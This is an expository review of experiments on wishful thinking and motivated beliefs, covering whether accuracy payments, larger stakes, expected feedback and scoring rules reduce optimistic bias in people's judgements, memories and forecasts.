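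This fits the idea that payment works by getting people to gather better evidence, but these groups give it only weak support. People reported their own counting afterward. Response times suggest the reports were broadly honest, but 14 seconds is quick for 100 dots, so some people who said they "always" counted probably counted only part of the array. With 36 people in that group, a moderate bias could also have gone undetected.

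Participants also chose for themselves whether to count. Someone who counted only when £10 was at stake would naturally answer "sometimes", so that group contains many of the people who responded most to the bonus. They may differ from the others in ways besides counting. A significant result in one of three groups is also weaker evidence than it would be on its own when researchers tested the groups after failing to find an effect in the whole sample.

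Better support comes from the difficulty of the patterns, which the researchers did control. In all four experiments, the bias was larger when the pattern was harder to make out. In Experiment 1, it was about 2.5 points for the easy and medium tilts and about 8 for the hardest. Better evidence therefore seems to reduce wishful thinking, whether or not money prompted anyone to look for it. It is still uncertain how often a payment leads people to obtain that evidence. In Experiment 4, more than half of the participants never counted, even for a chance at £10.

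### Larger losses and recent losses

Experiment 2 also varied the outcome stake. In one part, participants started with 50 pence and could lose 10 pence at a time. In another, they started with £25 and could lose £5 at a time. Their anxiety about losing money, rated on a five-point scale, averaged 3.39 with the small losses and 4.15 with the large ones. The bias was 2.7 points larger with the large losses, a difference that could be due to chance.

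Making the loss fifty times larger therefore had at most a modest effect. But people were already surprisingly anxious about losing 10 pence. In both parts, each loss took a fifth of their starting money and set off the same exploding bag, so the small loss may have felt more like the large one than the amounts suggest.

A shock or a loss didn't reduce the bias on the trials that followed in any of the four experiments, even though a participant who picks the harmless tilt and then gets a shock knows that she was wrong. The bias also showed no consistent trend over time. In Experiment 1 it was more than twice as large in the first half as in the second, though that difference may be due to chance. It grew in Experiment 3 and didn't change significantly in the other two.

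### Losses and gains

In Experiment 5, Engelmann and colleagues presented the same expected payment as a loss to half of 600 participants and as a gain to the other half. The loss group started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever one of the two tilts appeared. The gain group started with nothing and gained 50 pence whenever one of the two tilts appeared. Both groups could expect to finish the 32 trials with £8. Everyone could also earn a £1 bonus for accuracy on one randomly drawn trial.

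People facing losses showed a bias of about 14 points. Those facing gains leaned the other way and were about 5 points less accurate when the pattern brought them money.

The gain group reported less anxiety and more excitement, so Engelmann and colleagues think that fear drives wishful thinking more strongly than the hope of a gain does. They also consider whether hedging explains the gain group's pessimism. Someone who says that she did not see the winning pattern collects the bonus exactly when she misses the 50 pence. Among people who described themselves as risk-takers, who have less reason to hedge, the pessimism was small and could have been due to chance. But hedging is a somewhat weak explanation for the difference between the groups, because the sums were identical and a cautious person had just as much reason to hedge against a loss. The researchers suggest that the opportunity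 to hedge is less obvious when it means setting a possible bonus against a possible loss.

### Farmers and bakers

Most earlier experiments, including Mayraz's, used gains. In his experiment, "farmers" hoped for a high wheat price and "bakers" for a low one. His participants were 145 Oxford students, and he excluded anyone studying economics, finance or business. Each student saw 12 price charts that stopped before day 100 and forecast the price on that day, which could be anywhere from £4,000 to £16,000. Every £1,000 of profit on paper was worth £1 in cash. The best possible forecast earned a bonus of £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session.

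Farmers' forecasts were £452 higher than bakers' on average. This figure excludes 13 students who admitted afterwards that they had sometimes reported a number other than their best guess. With them included, the difference was £390.

The table compares Mayraz's findings with the proportional fall that Brunnermeier and Parker's theory predicts, starting from his estimate at £1.

| Largest bonus | Predicted bias | Observed bias | Standard error |
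|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | | £298 | £164 |
| £2 | £149 | £569 | £328 |
| £5 | £60 | £645 | £210 |

The apparent rise could easily be due to chance, but the data are hard to reconcile with the predicted fall (p = 0.014). A smaller fall remains possible. The estimate for the £2 bonus is imprecise because only two sessions used it, one with 13 farmers and the other with 13 bakers. Hedging can't explain why the bias didn't shrink, because more hedging at the larger bonus would have made the bias look smaller.

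Mayraz also worried that students might think the task was hopeless and just name the price they wanted. In that case, the least confident students should have been the most biased. But the bias was £628 among the more confident half and £276 among the others. It was also larger among students who thought that market prices are predictable (£613, compared with £292 among the rest). Neither difference is quite conclusive, but both go against the idea that the bias came from students who saw no point in trying.

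As with the briefly flashed striped patch, extra effort could do little to improve people's predictions from the charts. Students could study a price history for as long as they liked, since the next chart appeared only when everyone in the room had finished, but they couldn't learn much more about the price on day 100 by doing so.

Mayraz also halved the outcome stake, to 50 pence for every £1,000 of profit. The estimated bias roughly halved, from £495 to £260. Only 26 students took part in the low-stake sessions, so this result is compatible both with a bias proportional to the stake and with no effect of the stake.

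His basic finding has not held up well. In *Farmers and Bakers*, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) ran a modified version of the experiment with 181 people on Prolific. They used 20 charts based on the share prices of agricultural companies and added a neutral group of neither farmers nor bakers. This time the bakers forecast higher prices, by $427 on average. Only farmers with a high tolerance for risk were optimistic. This pattern again looks a little like hedging, and it resembles the pessimism about gains in Engelmann and colleagues' fifth experiment.

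Everyone in this study could earn the same $10 for an accurate forecast, so it doesn't test whether larger payments reduce bias. But it does weaken the original test, because the bias's failure to shrink with a larger bonus is less informative if the bias doesn't reliably appear when people hope for gains.

Huseynov and colleagues also asked cattle producers to act as buyers or sellers and predict the market prices of bulls they saw on video. The producers were optimistic, but the optimism disappeared when they also received figures on the bulls' breeding value. The reward for accuracy was $10 in both cases, so better information removed the optimism, which larger bonuses had failed to do elsewhere. The paper gives few details of this experiment.

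### When the payment adds to the hope

Coutts (2019), in *Testing models of belief bias*, asked participants to state the probability of events that would bring them money, and varied both the prize for the event and the payment for accuracy. Larger accuracy payments led people to state higher probabilities, in many cases further from the truth.

The likely reason is the matching-probabilities method. Suppose a woman will win a prize if some event happens, and she states a 70% chance. If the computer draws a number below 70, her accuracy payment also depends on the event happening. Raising that payment from £3 to £20 means she stands to gain £17 more if it does. The larger payment therefore encourages accuracy, but it also raises her stake in the outcome, which encourages wishful thinking. Engelmann and colleagues' shock experiment avoids this problem because the payment depends on whether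 her answer is right, not on whether the patch was the harmless one.

In *Testing Models of Belief Bias*, an earlier version of the paper, Coutts (2015) took the result as support for Bracha and Brown's theory, in which only the mental effort of distorting reality limits optimism. In the published version, he describes the rise as consistent with a role for mental effort but concludes that, overall, neither this theory nor Brunnermeier and Parker's explains how beliefs respond to money. According to Engelmann and colleagues, the optimism appeared in only one of his three tasks.

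In an older experiment by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, as Engelmann and colleagues describe it, people's beliefs were more favourably biased when the prize for a hoped-for outcome was high and the reward for accuracy was low than when the prize was low and the reward was high. A trade-off between comfort and the money lost through inaccuracy would produce this result. A related problem is that the prize and the reward changed together, so the larger prize alone could have caused the whole difference.

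### Which predictions survive

The simplest cost-benefit theory, in which only the expected losses from error limit wishful thinking, fits the results of Experiment 2 poorly. Under that theory, raising the bonus from 10 pence to £8 should have cut the bias from 16.6 points to about 0.2, but the bias stayed the same.

Engelmann and colleagues' original formula can still fit the results of Experiment 2 if self-deception takes enough mental effort. That effort would have to count for more than two and a half times as much as the £8 prize, though this figure is rough because they designed the formula for payments that depend on stated confidence. The data don't rule this out. But if mental effort is the main thing keeping people realistic, raising the penalty for an error by a few pounds will hardly help, which is also what the rival theories predict.

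Mayraz's theory and the theory of a limit set by the evidence both fit the payment results, but neither predicted the results for gains. In Mayraz's theory, the two groups in Experiment 5 should be equally biased, because they faced the same differences in money. He could reply that people care more about losing 50 pence than about gaining it. That would explain a weaker bias for gains, but a reversed bias needs another explanation, such as hedging. The theory of a limit doesn't predict a reversed bias either, because people who hope for a gain should also bias their beliefs as far as the evidence allows. Another weakness is that Engelmann and colleagues devised this theory after seeing the results it explains.

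Varying the size of the loss should distinguish these two theories, since only Mayraz's predicts a larger bias when more is at stake. Engelmann and colleagues interpret their result as evidence for a limit. But reported anxiety rose by only about a fifth when the loss went from 10 pence to £5. If dread rose by a similar proportion, and bias is proportional to dread, the bias would have gone from about 15 points to about 18, which is very close to what happened. A five-point scale is too crude a measure of dread for this calculation to defend Mayraz's theory, or the cost-benefit formula, which makes the same prediction about losses. But the calculation does mean that the experiment was a weak test of whether more frightening outcomes produce more wishful thinking. A better test would need two threats that differ much more in how frightening people find them.

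## Experiments on flattering beliefs about oneself

If accuracy payments work by getting people to find better evidence, they should improve people's beliefs about their past test results more than their beliefs about a briefly shown image. Someone asked how she did in a test last month might remember the result if she tried, and there may be a record of it. A participant who saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds has no more evidence to consult, however much money she could win.

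People enjoy thinking well of themselves, which gives them a reason to hold flattering beliefs. Economists call this pleasure ego utility. Unlike the dread of a shock, it doesn't depend on anything that is about to happen.

### Bad news that fades

*The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) studied how people's opinions of themselves change after feedback. Participants took an intelligence test and received some information about their rank. Zimmermann measured their beliefs about their rank either the same day or a month later.

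Good news had a lasting effect. Bad news lowered people's opinion of themselves at first, but the effect faded over the month. Zimmermann reports in an appendix that beliefs were about the same immediately after the feedback and 15 minutes later, so the effect hadn't begun to fade by then. People's memories of the feedback were also biased towards good news.

The delay helps to rule out boasting. Someone who wanted to impress the experimenter could have dismissed the bad news immediately, but at that point people took good and bad news about equally seriously. Boasting would explain the results only if it became more tempting over the month. That is possible, because it is easier to claim a high rank when you can blame a poor memory, but real forgetting is the simpler explanation.

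Zimmermann also found that paying people for accurate beliefs weakened the pattern. The money may have led them to search their memories for longer, or only made them willing to admit what they already remembered. The lopsided recall is some evidence for the first explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because a person who is only pretending to have forgotten can also stop pretending when paid to be accurate.

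Zimmermann describes the effect of payment as consistent with theory. The effect fits the cost-benefit account, but if the payment improved recall, it fits the theory that evidence limits motivated belief equally well.

### Students who misremember their marks

When accuracy becomes important, people might stop distorting their memories, or they might keep distorting them and correct the final answer. In *The Malleability of Motivated Beliefs*, Liu and Wang tried to find out which by studying school applications in Baoding, a city in northern China. The best high schools there have room for about 30% of students and select them by an entrance exam. Students can apply to only one of these schools and must choose it before they know their score.

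Suppose a student prefers a school that usually requires 580 points to one that usually requires 550. If she will score 590, she should apply to the first. If she will score only 560, the first school will probably reject her, and she will at best get a leftover place at a school she didn't choose.

After the exam, students receive the correct answers and the marking scheme, and they have a week to estimate their scores. Liu and Wang surveyed them on the day they submitted their choices. The 302 students in the final sample reported the estimates they had already made. They also tried to recall, without checking, their scores in a mock exam taken a month before the real one.

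The students remembered doing better on the mock exam than they had. The average total they recalled was about 10 points, or 0.1 standard deviations, above the true average of 441. About 59% remembered too high a score and 35% too low a score. Their estimates for the entrance exam were on average 3 points below the true average of 545, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and Wang had also asked 51 experts, mainly Chinese economists who knew the admission system, to predict the results. The experts expected students to remember their mock exam scores nearly accurately and overestimate their entrance exam scores.

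Students left out 18% of the mock scores, and those who had improved since the mock exam were more likely to leave theirs out. Even if every missing answer had been exactly right, the average recalled score would still have been too high by 0.09 standard deviations.

### Where the correction happens

The students' estimates were right even though the survey shows that they misremembered their mock scores, at least on the day they submitted their choices. They might have ignored their memories and looked up the mock results in the official records, which were available. Or they might have relied on their inflated memories and then lowered their estimates.

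Liu and Wang describe the process with a formula. Let m be the mock score a student remembers, s the score she gives herself using the marking scheme, and α the weight she puts on her memory. Before any final correction, her estimate is

αm + (1 − α)s

The weight α on the remembered mock score is larger when a student finds it hard to mark her own answers, as with an essay. Suppose she deserves 80 in both exams, but remembers getting 86 in the mock. She now marks her exam answers at 80. If α is 0.4, the formula gives an estimate of 82.4. If she writes down 80, she has lowered that estimate by 2.4 points before reporting it.

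Students seem to have relied mainly on memory for their estimates, although they could have looked up their mock results. If they had looked them up, their estimates should have followed the actual scores more closely than the remembered ones. In four of the six subject exams, the remembered score strongly predicted the estimate and the actual score added little. The two scores counted about equally in the physics and chemistry exam and in the history and politics exam.

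This evidence is a little weaker because students recalled their mock scores after estimating their entrance scores. A student who had just made a high estimate might have inferred that she had also done well in the mock. Her memory would then match her estimate without having influenced it.

Liu and Wang can't observe the final correction, so they infer it from the difference between a student's estimate and the figure the formula gives with her actual entrance score in place of s. Estimates averaged 0.12 standard deviations below that figure, which Liu and Wang interpret as a conscious correction. They think students sense that they tend to be overconfident but don't realize that their memories are the cause.

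But once memories were too high and estimates were about right, the estimates were almost bound to fall short of the formula on average. Something other than self-knowledge could have lowered the estimates. Students may have marked their own papers harshly. Also, the average score was about 100 points higher in the entrance exam than in the mock, so students who started from their mock scores had to add a lot. If they added slightly too little, their estimates would fall short of the formula.

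The supposed correction is also larger than the error it would have to offset. The average weight on memory was about 0.44, so memories that were 0.1 standard deviations too high would have raised the final estimates by only about 0.04 standard deviations.

Better evidence comes from differences between students. The most prestigious school takes about 15% of the students from each middle school, so the top tenth could be almost certain of a place wherever they applied. They were the only tenth whose estimates weren't below the formula's result, and they overestimated their scores by 0.1 standard deviations. This suggests that students are more realistic when they have a decision to get right. But the group had only about 30 members, its overestimate narrowly misses significance at the 5% level, and the best students may be more self-assured for other reasons. Another 24 students, whose scores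 were so low that they would have to retake the exam whatever they had estimated, didn't clearly overestimate.

The correction also grew with uncertainty. Liu and Wang asked students for the highest and lowest scores they thought plausible. The most certain students made almost no correction, and the least certain took off about 0.2 standard deviations. Liu and Wang suggest that students know they are most likely to be overconfident when they are unsure. But a cautious applicant would behave the same way. An estimate that is too high may lose her a place, so when she is unsure she might plan around a lower score than she expects.

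Liu and Wang call the evidence for a conscious correction suggestive. They propose a laboratory experiment in which people first state a belief with little at stake and can then revise it after the stakes rise. If people mostly revised downward, researchers could observe the correction directly instead of inferring it from a formula.

The realistic estimates were useful, whatever produced them. If all students had applied according to their estimates, 82% would have chosen the best school that their real score allowed, and 10% would have aimed too high. Liu and Wang calculate that 25% would have aimed too high if students had overestimated their entrance scores as much as they did when recalling their mock scores. The 25% is a worst case, because less than half of the error in memory would have carried over into the estimates.

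### When the truth is about to come out

The students in Baoding had another reason to be realistic because they would see their real scores a week later. A flattering belief gives less pleasure if it can't last, and it may make the disappointment worse.

Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, ran a laboratory experiment in which participants solved puzzles like those in an intelligence test. They then stated how likely they thought they were to hold each rank in a group of four. Drobner told some participants that they would learn their true rank by the end of the experiment, and others that they would not. Everyone then received several pieces of imperfect feedback and stated their beliefs again.

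Drobner tested for bias by comparing each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 50% chance of being in the top half and receives a signal that is right two-thirds of the time. Good news should raise her estimate to 67%, and bad news should lower it to 33%. If her estimate rises to 67% after good news but falls only to 40% after bad news, she is updating optimistically.

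People who expected to learn their rank gave good and bad news the weight they deserved. Those who didn't expect to learn it updated optimistically. They also protected themselves by rating the test as more relevant to success in studies and work after good news than after bad news.

Drobner paid for decisions in both groups, so the prospect of learning one's true rank had an effect that the payments alone did not. A payment for accuracy makes errors more expensive, whereas this prospect reduces what a person gains from a flattering belief by shortening the time she can enjoy it.

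This could also explain why earlier studies disagree. Drobner lists 15 studies from psychology and neuroscience in which people estimated their chances of, for example, getting a disease and then learned how common it was. Fourteen found optimistic updating. Eight economic studies, mostly about performance in a test, gave mixed results. The psychologists' participants could not learn the truth during the experiment, while the economists' participants may have expected to. But the psychologists also didn't pay for accuracy, so comparing the two fields, unlike Drobner's own experiment, can't separate the effect of payment from that of expecting to learn the truth.

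Outside the laboratory, people usually have to wait longer to learn the truth. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2025), participants received imperfect feedback on a similar test and knew they would not learn their true rank until four weeks later. They gave bad news less weight than good news. Those who considered the test important to their self-image also remembered the feedback in a biased way.

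All of these participants faced the same four-week wait, so the experiment doesn't show how bias changes as the wait gets longer. Together with Drobner's results, it suggests that people stay realistic only when they expect to learn the truth soon, and that a month is long enough for them to enjoy a flattering belief. The students in Baoding, who had only a week to wait, fit this pattern, but the comparison is loose because the tests and feedback differed between the studies. The findings also differ on when the bias begins. Cordes and colleagues found it in how people responded to the feedback, while Zimmermann found that it developed afterwards.

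### Debaters who come to believe their side

People may hold a convenient belief because it helps them persuade others, as well as because it is comforting. A lawyer, for example, may argue better if she believes in her client's case. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this at four international debating competitions, where the organisers decide at random who argues for a motion and who against. Any difference in belief between the two sides must therefore result from which side the debaters were assigned to argue.

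The 473 debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and weren't allowed to do any research. Just before the debate, they stated how likely they thought a factual claim was to be true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one claim was that over 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the United Kingdom. If true, this would help the debaters who supported the motion. Participants also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates on the same motion taking place in other rooms, where their own skill had no effect.

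At the start of the competitions, the two sides had the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side rated claims that helped its case as more likely to be true than its opponents did, by an average of 7 percentage points. The sides also differed by 6 points in how likely they thought the motion's supporters were to win in the other rooms. An hour of debate didn't clearly change either difference, although Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters could list more of the other side's arguments afterwards, 3.5 on average compared with 2.8. Much of the disagreement about facts remained the next day.

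In two of the competitions, the prize for accuracy was €5 for some questions and €50 for others. The table shows the gap between the two sides before the debate, in percentage points.

| Belief | Gap with €5 | Gap with €50 | Change | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 7.5 | 8.1 | +0.6 | 3.0 |
| Which side will win in other rooms | 9.0 | 5.0 | −4.1 | 2.6 |

Schwardmann and colleagues describe self-persuasion as robust to the tenfold increase. That is fair for the factual claims, although the data are compatible with a fall of up to about 5 points. It is too strong for the predictions about other rooms, where the gap fell by almost half and the data are compatible with both no change and the gap disappearing.

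The simplest cost-benefit theory predicts a 90% fall. The results for factual claims rule this out, but the results for the other rooms do not.

These payments also do little to deter small exaggerations by debaters who want to support their side. A debater's chance of winning the €50 prize was 1 minus the square of the difference between her stated probability and the truth, which counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Overstating a belief by 3.5 percentage points, half the gap between the sides, lowers her expected winnings by about 6 cents.

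Schwardmann and colleagues put the average loss higher, at about €2 for the €50 prize. They compared the debaters with the adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend. Adjudicators also tend to know more about debating and weren't about to give a speech, so self-persuasion may not explain the whole difference.

Debaters with more than the median number of years in debating showed about half as much bias on factual claims as the others, but just as much when predicting who would win. People in the debating world know about this bias. Adjudicators who predicted the debaters' answers expected an even larger gap on factual claims than the one that appeared.

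Believing in one's side may also help a debater win. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters scored higher when their beliefs happened to match the side they had been given. Similarly, a student may need confidence in order to revise for an exam. Someone who has travelled to a tournament may care more about winning the debate than about earning €50 for accurate beliefs.

### Evidence that a person can recover

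Schwardmann and colleagues trace part of the bias to preparation. Debaters spent their 15 minutes thinking mainly of arguments for their own side, and then seemed not to allow for how one-sided those arguments were. They saw the size of the prize only when they reached the survey question, when it was too late to change how they had prepared and they had just a few minutes to answer.

Someone trying to remember a test result is in a better position, because if she received both good and bad feedback, both may still be in her memory, even if the good news comes to mind first. Prior and colleagues suggested that partisans stop searching their memories once they find an answer that suits them. A person who enjoys thinking well of herself may do the same, and a payment gives her a reason to keep searching, much as the high bonus may have done for the people who counted dots.

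This would explain why payment reduced bias in Zimmermann's experiment but not in most of the experiments with patches. However, no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of belief directly, and they differ in other ways too. A person may find it easier to admit to a low rank than to change what she thinks she saw. If so, payment would affect her answer more than her belief.

Evidence also can't correct a belief if nobody looks for it. The students in Baoding could have checked their mock scores during the week when they made their estimates, and a place at a good school was worth far more to them than any laboratory prize. Most still seem to have relied on memory, presumably because they had no idea that it was wrong. A larger reward gives people a stronger reason to check what they doubt, but it may do little about a false memory that they don't doubt. In such cases, showing them the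 old score might help more.

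## Does the size or form of the payment matter?

Most of the accuracy payments described so far are small, enough to buy a coffee or a meal. Economists have long objected that people in experiments would reason properly if enough money depended on it. The form of a payment can also matter, because some schemes for rewarding honest beliefs change what people report.

### A month's income for a correct answer

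Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested the objection in Nairobi, where their research budget could fund much larger incentives. Each of the 1,236 participants, all university students, answered two questions of one type without a bonus, then two of another type with one. The bonus was either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), ordinary laboratory pay, or 13,000 shillings ($130), slightly more than the median participant earned in a month. The researchers paid for one of the two bonus questions, drawn at random, so with the larger bonus, a correct answer to either was worth about half a month's income on average.

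The questions covered four well-known reasoning errors:

- Base-rate neglect: 1% of women have breast cancer. A scan detects 80% of cancers, but 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. A woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer. Most people say far more, because they overlook how rare the disease is.
- Failure to think through possibilities: four cards show 3, 8, green and brown. Which ones should you turn over to check that every even-numbered card is green on the other side? The answer is 8 and brown, but many people choose 8 and green.
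- Trusting a first intuition: a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5, but 10 comes to mind first.
- Anchoring: students compared a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, with an arbitrary number and then estimated it. People's estimates tend to end up too close to the arbitrary number.

The first two tasks also had easier versions. In the easier card task, students had to work out which customers in a bar to check for under-age drinking.

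Students spent about as long on each question with the ordinary bonus as with no bonus. With the large bonus, they spent 39% longer than with the ordinary one, about 72 seconds more per question. The table shows that this extra time helped little. Its last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the improvement.

| Task | Correct with $1.30 | Change with $130 (points) | Largest likely improvement (points) |
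|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 38% | +10 | 18 |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | −3 | 4 |
| Base rates, easier version | 25% | +8 | 18 |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | −5 | 3 |
| Cards, easier version | 59% | +3 | 14 |

Only the improvement on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem was statistically significant. In the anchoring task, raising the arbitrary number by 10 raised the average estimate by about 5, whichever bonus was offered.

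A student who doubts the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle can check it. If the ball costs 10, the bat costs 110 and the total is 120, which is wrong. The scan problem has no such easy check, and a student who approaches it the wrong way can spend another minute on it and reach the same wrong answer. Among students with the same bonus, an extra minute on a question was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in the share of correct answers. Enke and colleagues conclude that people often lack "the right way of looking at the problem" rather than the willingness to work on it.

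Specialists expected the bonuses to improve performance more than they did. The researchers asked 68 people, mostly professional experimental economists, to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by about a quarter with the ordinary bonus and by another quarter with the large one.

However, these errors are not motivated beliefs, because a student has no reason to hope that the ball costs 10 shillings. In the cost-benefit account, a payment works by outweighing the comfort that a false belief provides. These errors provided none, so the Nairobi results don't count against that account. They are more relevant to the other way a payment could work, which is by getting people to put in more effort and so reach a better-founded belief. Even a month's income does little if people don't know how to use the extra effort.

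The two kinds of error can also bias a belief in opposite directions. A woman with a positive scan may overestimate her risk because she neglects the base rate, but fear may also lead her to underestimate it. If a large reward corrected only the error caused by fear, it would leave her further from the truth.

Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth had reached a similar conclusion about money in a 1999 review of 74 experiments. Most often, higher pay had no effect on average performance. When it did help, it was usually on tasks where trying harder produces better answers, such as some judgement tasks. They compared thinking to factory production, with effort as the labour and knowledge and skill as the capital, so paying people to try harder achieves little if they lack the necessary knowledge or skill.

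The same rule fits much of the evidence on wishful thinking. Payment seemed to help people who could count dots or search their memories, but not people judging a briefly shown patch. No one in these experiments was offered anything close to a month's income for giving up a comforting belief, so the effect of such a sum is unknown.

### Football fans with $50 at stake

In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) offered a larger payment for accuracy about something that people cared about. In September 2010, they asked 770 fans of American football to predict the winner of a single game a few days away. For 407 of them, the game involved their favourite team. The other 363 were neutrals, whose game involved neither their favourite team nor their least favourite. A correct prediction earned some fans a $5 gift certificate and others a $50 one.

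Each fan made only one paid prediction, so the full $50 depended on it. If a fan's team has a 35% chance of winning, predicting a win instead of a loss costs him an average of $1.50 with the small prize and $15 with the large one. The fans also knew a lot about the teams, so few were just guessing.

With $5 at stake, 81.0% of fans predicted that their own team would win, and with $50 at stake 75.7% did. The difference could easily be due to chance. Many of these predictions were sensible, because bookmakers favoured the fan's own team in 54.5% of cases. The share of fans who picked their own team was 26.5 percentage points above that figure with $5 at stake and 21.2 points above it with $50, so the excess fell by a fifth. With samples of this size, the true fall could be anything from nothing to about half.

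The larger prize may have reduced the optimism, but it clearly didn't eliminate it. The odds that fans of the weaker team would predict a win for the stronger team were only about a fifth of the odds for neutrals.

Some fans may have backed their team out of loyalty without expecting it to win. To check this, Simmons and Massey looked separately at 313 participants they called true believers. These participants gave their predicted winner more than a 50% chance, and said that they genuinely believed their prediction, would be more surprised if that team lost than if it won, and were extremely motivated to be accurate. They were also optimistic, though somewhat less than the whole sample. This helps but is not conclusive, because a fan who picks his team out of loyalty may also say he believes in it for the same reason.

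Fans' feelings about betting could also distort the comparison in either direction. A larger prize makes it more attractive to hedge emotionally by betting against one's own team, which would look like a fall in optimism. A fan who refuses to bet against his team would look sincerely optimistic even when offered $50 for accuracy. Simmons and Massey acknowledge that people who stay optimistic for $50 might not do so for $5,000 or $50,000.

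The fans knew that they would soon learn the result, but they stayed optimistic. In Drobner's experiment, by contrast, people who expected to learn their true rank updated their beliefs without bias. Experience didn't remove fans' optimism either. In Massey, Simmons and Armor's *Hope Over Experience* (2011), fans made predictions every week of the 2008 season, earned money for accuracy and saw the results each week, but they were still too optimistic about their favourite teams at the end of it. One possible explanation for the difference from Drobner's result is that a low rank in an intelligence test reflects badly on the person who predicted a high one, whereas a fan whose team loses can blame the referee.

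### Tasks that people expect to do

Lench and Ditto (2008), in *Automatic optimism*, told people how common various good and bad life events were. People judged the good events more likely to happen to them than equally common bad events. Lench and Ditto consider this optimism a quick, automatic reaction. If so, people don't weigh it against the consequences of an error, and a payment could reduce it only by prompting them to check their first impression.

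Some consequences seem to make people more realistic. In *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, Armor and Sackett (2006) asked people to predict how well they would perform a task. In three experiments, people who did not expect to do the task overestimated their performance, often by a large margin, while those who expected to do it were less optimistic.

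This is a larger effect than most payments have had, but the prospect of a real task changes several things at once. A person who is about to do the task will soon learn her score, and she may dread falling short of her own prediction. She may also think about the task in more detail, whereas if it were only hypothetical she could imagine an easy version or herself on a good day. The comparison doesn't show that a reward for accuracy would have had the same effect, and it fits better with Drobner's results.

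### When the scoring rule changes the answer

A fan who has to name a winner can simply be offered a prize for being right. Researchers who want to measure how confident people are need a more complicated scheme, and many use the binarized scoring rule. In theory, it works for anyone who wants to maximize their chance of winning the prize, however much they dislike risk.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether it also works in practice. They told students the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked how likely red was. A student told "8 in 10" only had to answer 80%.

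Under the rule, a student who reports a probability q for red wins $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. The table applies this rule to a case where the true probability of red is 80%.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of the prize if red | Chance of the prize if blue | Overall chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
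| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The honest answer gives a student the best overall chance of winning. Compared with that answer, saying 70% raises her chance by 15 points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 if it is red, which looks like a good deal to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. Even a student who remembers this loses only 8 cents on average by saying 70%. Saying 50% guarantees her a 75% chance whichever color the urn is, and some students said afterwards that this was why they chose it.

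Two groups of students read a probability and were asked to report it for a chance to win $8. Both were told that honesty gave them the best chance of winning, but only the first group saw the chances of winning for each possible answer. In that group, 41.5% of answers differed from the probability students had just read, compared with 21.7% in the second group. Seeing the chances of winning also pulled answers towards 50%. When the true probability was not 50%, 28% of the first group's answers were too close to 50%, compared with 6% of the second group's.

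The difference shows that confusion about the question wasn't the main problem. In another treatment, students started without the figures but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned them. The share of wrong answers rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also offered 162 people the same pairs of chances without asking for a belief, and most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance.

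The pull towards the middle can make payment appear to reduce wishful thinking. Suppose people who hope for an event believe it has an 80% chance, and people who fear it believe it has a 70% chance. Given the average pull that Danz and colleagues estimate, the two groups would report about 71% and 67% under the scoring rule. A researcher who compared these reports with honest unpaid answers would conclude that payment had cut the bias from 10 points to 4, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

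It can also hide a real improvement. Suppose a woman believes she has a 30% chance of winning a prize, when the evidence supports only 20%. If payment makes her think again and lower her belief to 20%, the same pull would raise her report to about 29%, and the payment would seem to have had almost no effect.

Danz and colleagues looked for this kind of distortion in beliefs about oneself by repeating a well-known study of gender and competition. Without the figures, men rated their chance of coming first in a group of four 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. With the figures, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. Men's beliefs were further from the middle, so they had more room to move towards it. But the comparison included only 142 people, and going by the paper's standard errors, the change from 15 points to 4 could be due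 to chance.

Comparing two sizes of payment under the same rule is safer than comparing paid with unpaid answers. Schwardmann and colleagues' debaters faced this kind of rule with both the €5 and the €50 prize. If the rule pulled their answers towards the middle equally in both cases, it may have made the gap between the two sides of the debate look smaller, but it wouldn't have created a difference between the prizes. This assumes that a larger prize doesn't make people more tempted to give answers near the middle, an assumption Danz and colleagues did not test.

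Hiding the payment figures improves the answers, but this is hard to reconcile with the reason for paying people, which is that they should tell the truth because they understand what they stand to gain. If people answer more honestly when they can't see the incentives, they may be responding to the assurance that honesty is best rather than to the money.

### Asking without paying

If elaborate payments can make answers worse, researchers might do better to ask without paying for accuracy. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared plain unpaid questions with two paid methods, the binarized scoring rule and a version of the matching-probabilities method. The paid methods took people more time and effort. The scoring rule produced systematically larger errors than the unpaid questions, and the matching method also reduced accuracy,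 but by less.

People who were good with probabilities made fewer errors than others under the matching method, but not under the scoring rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the centre that published the paper, people who found the matching method difficult often tried harder and became more accurate as a result. This didn't happen with the scoring rule.

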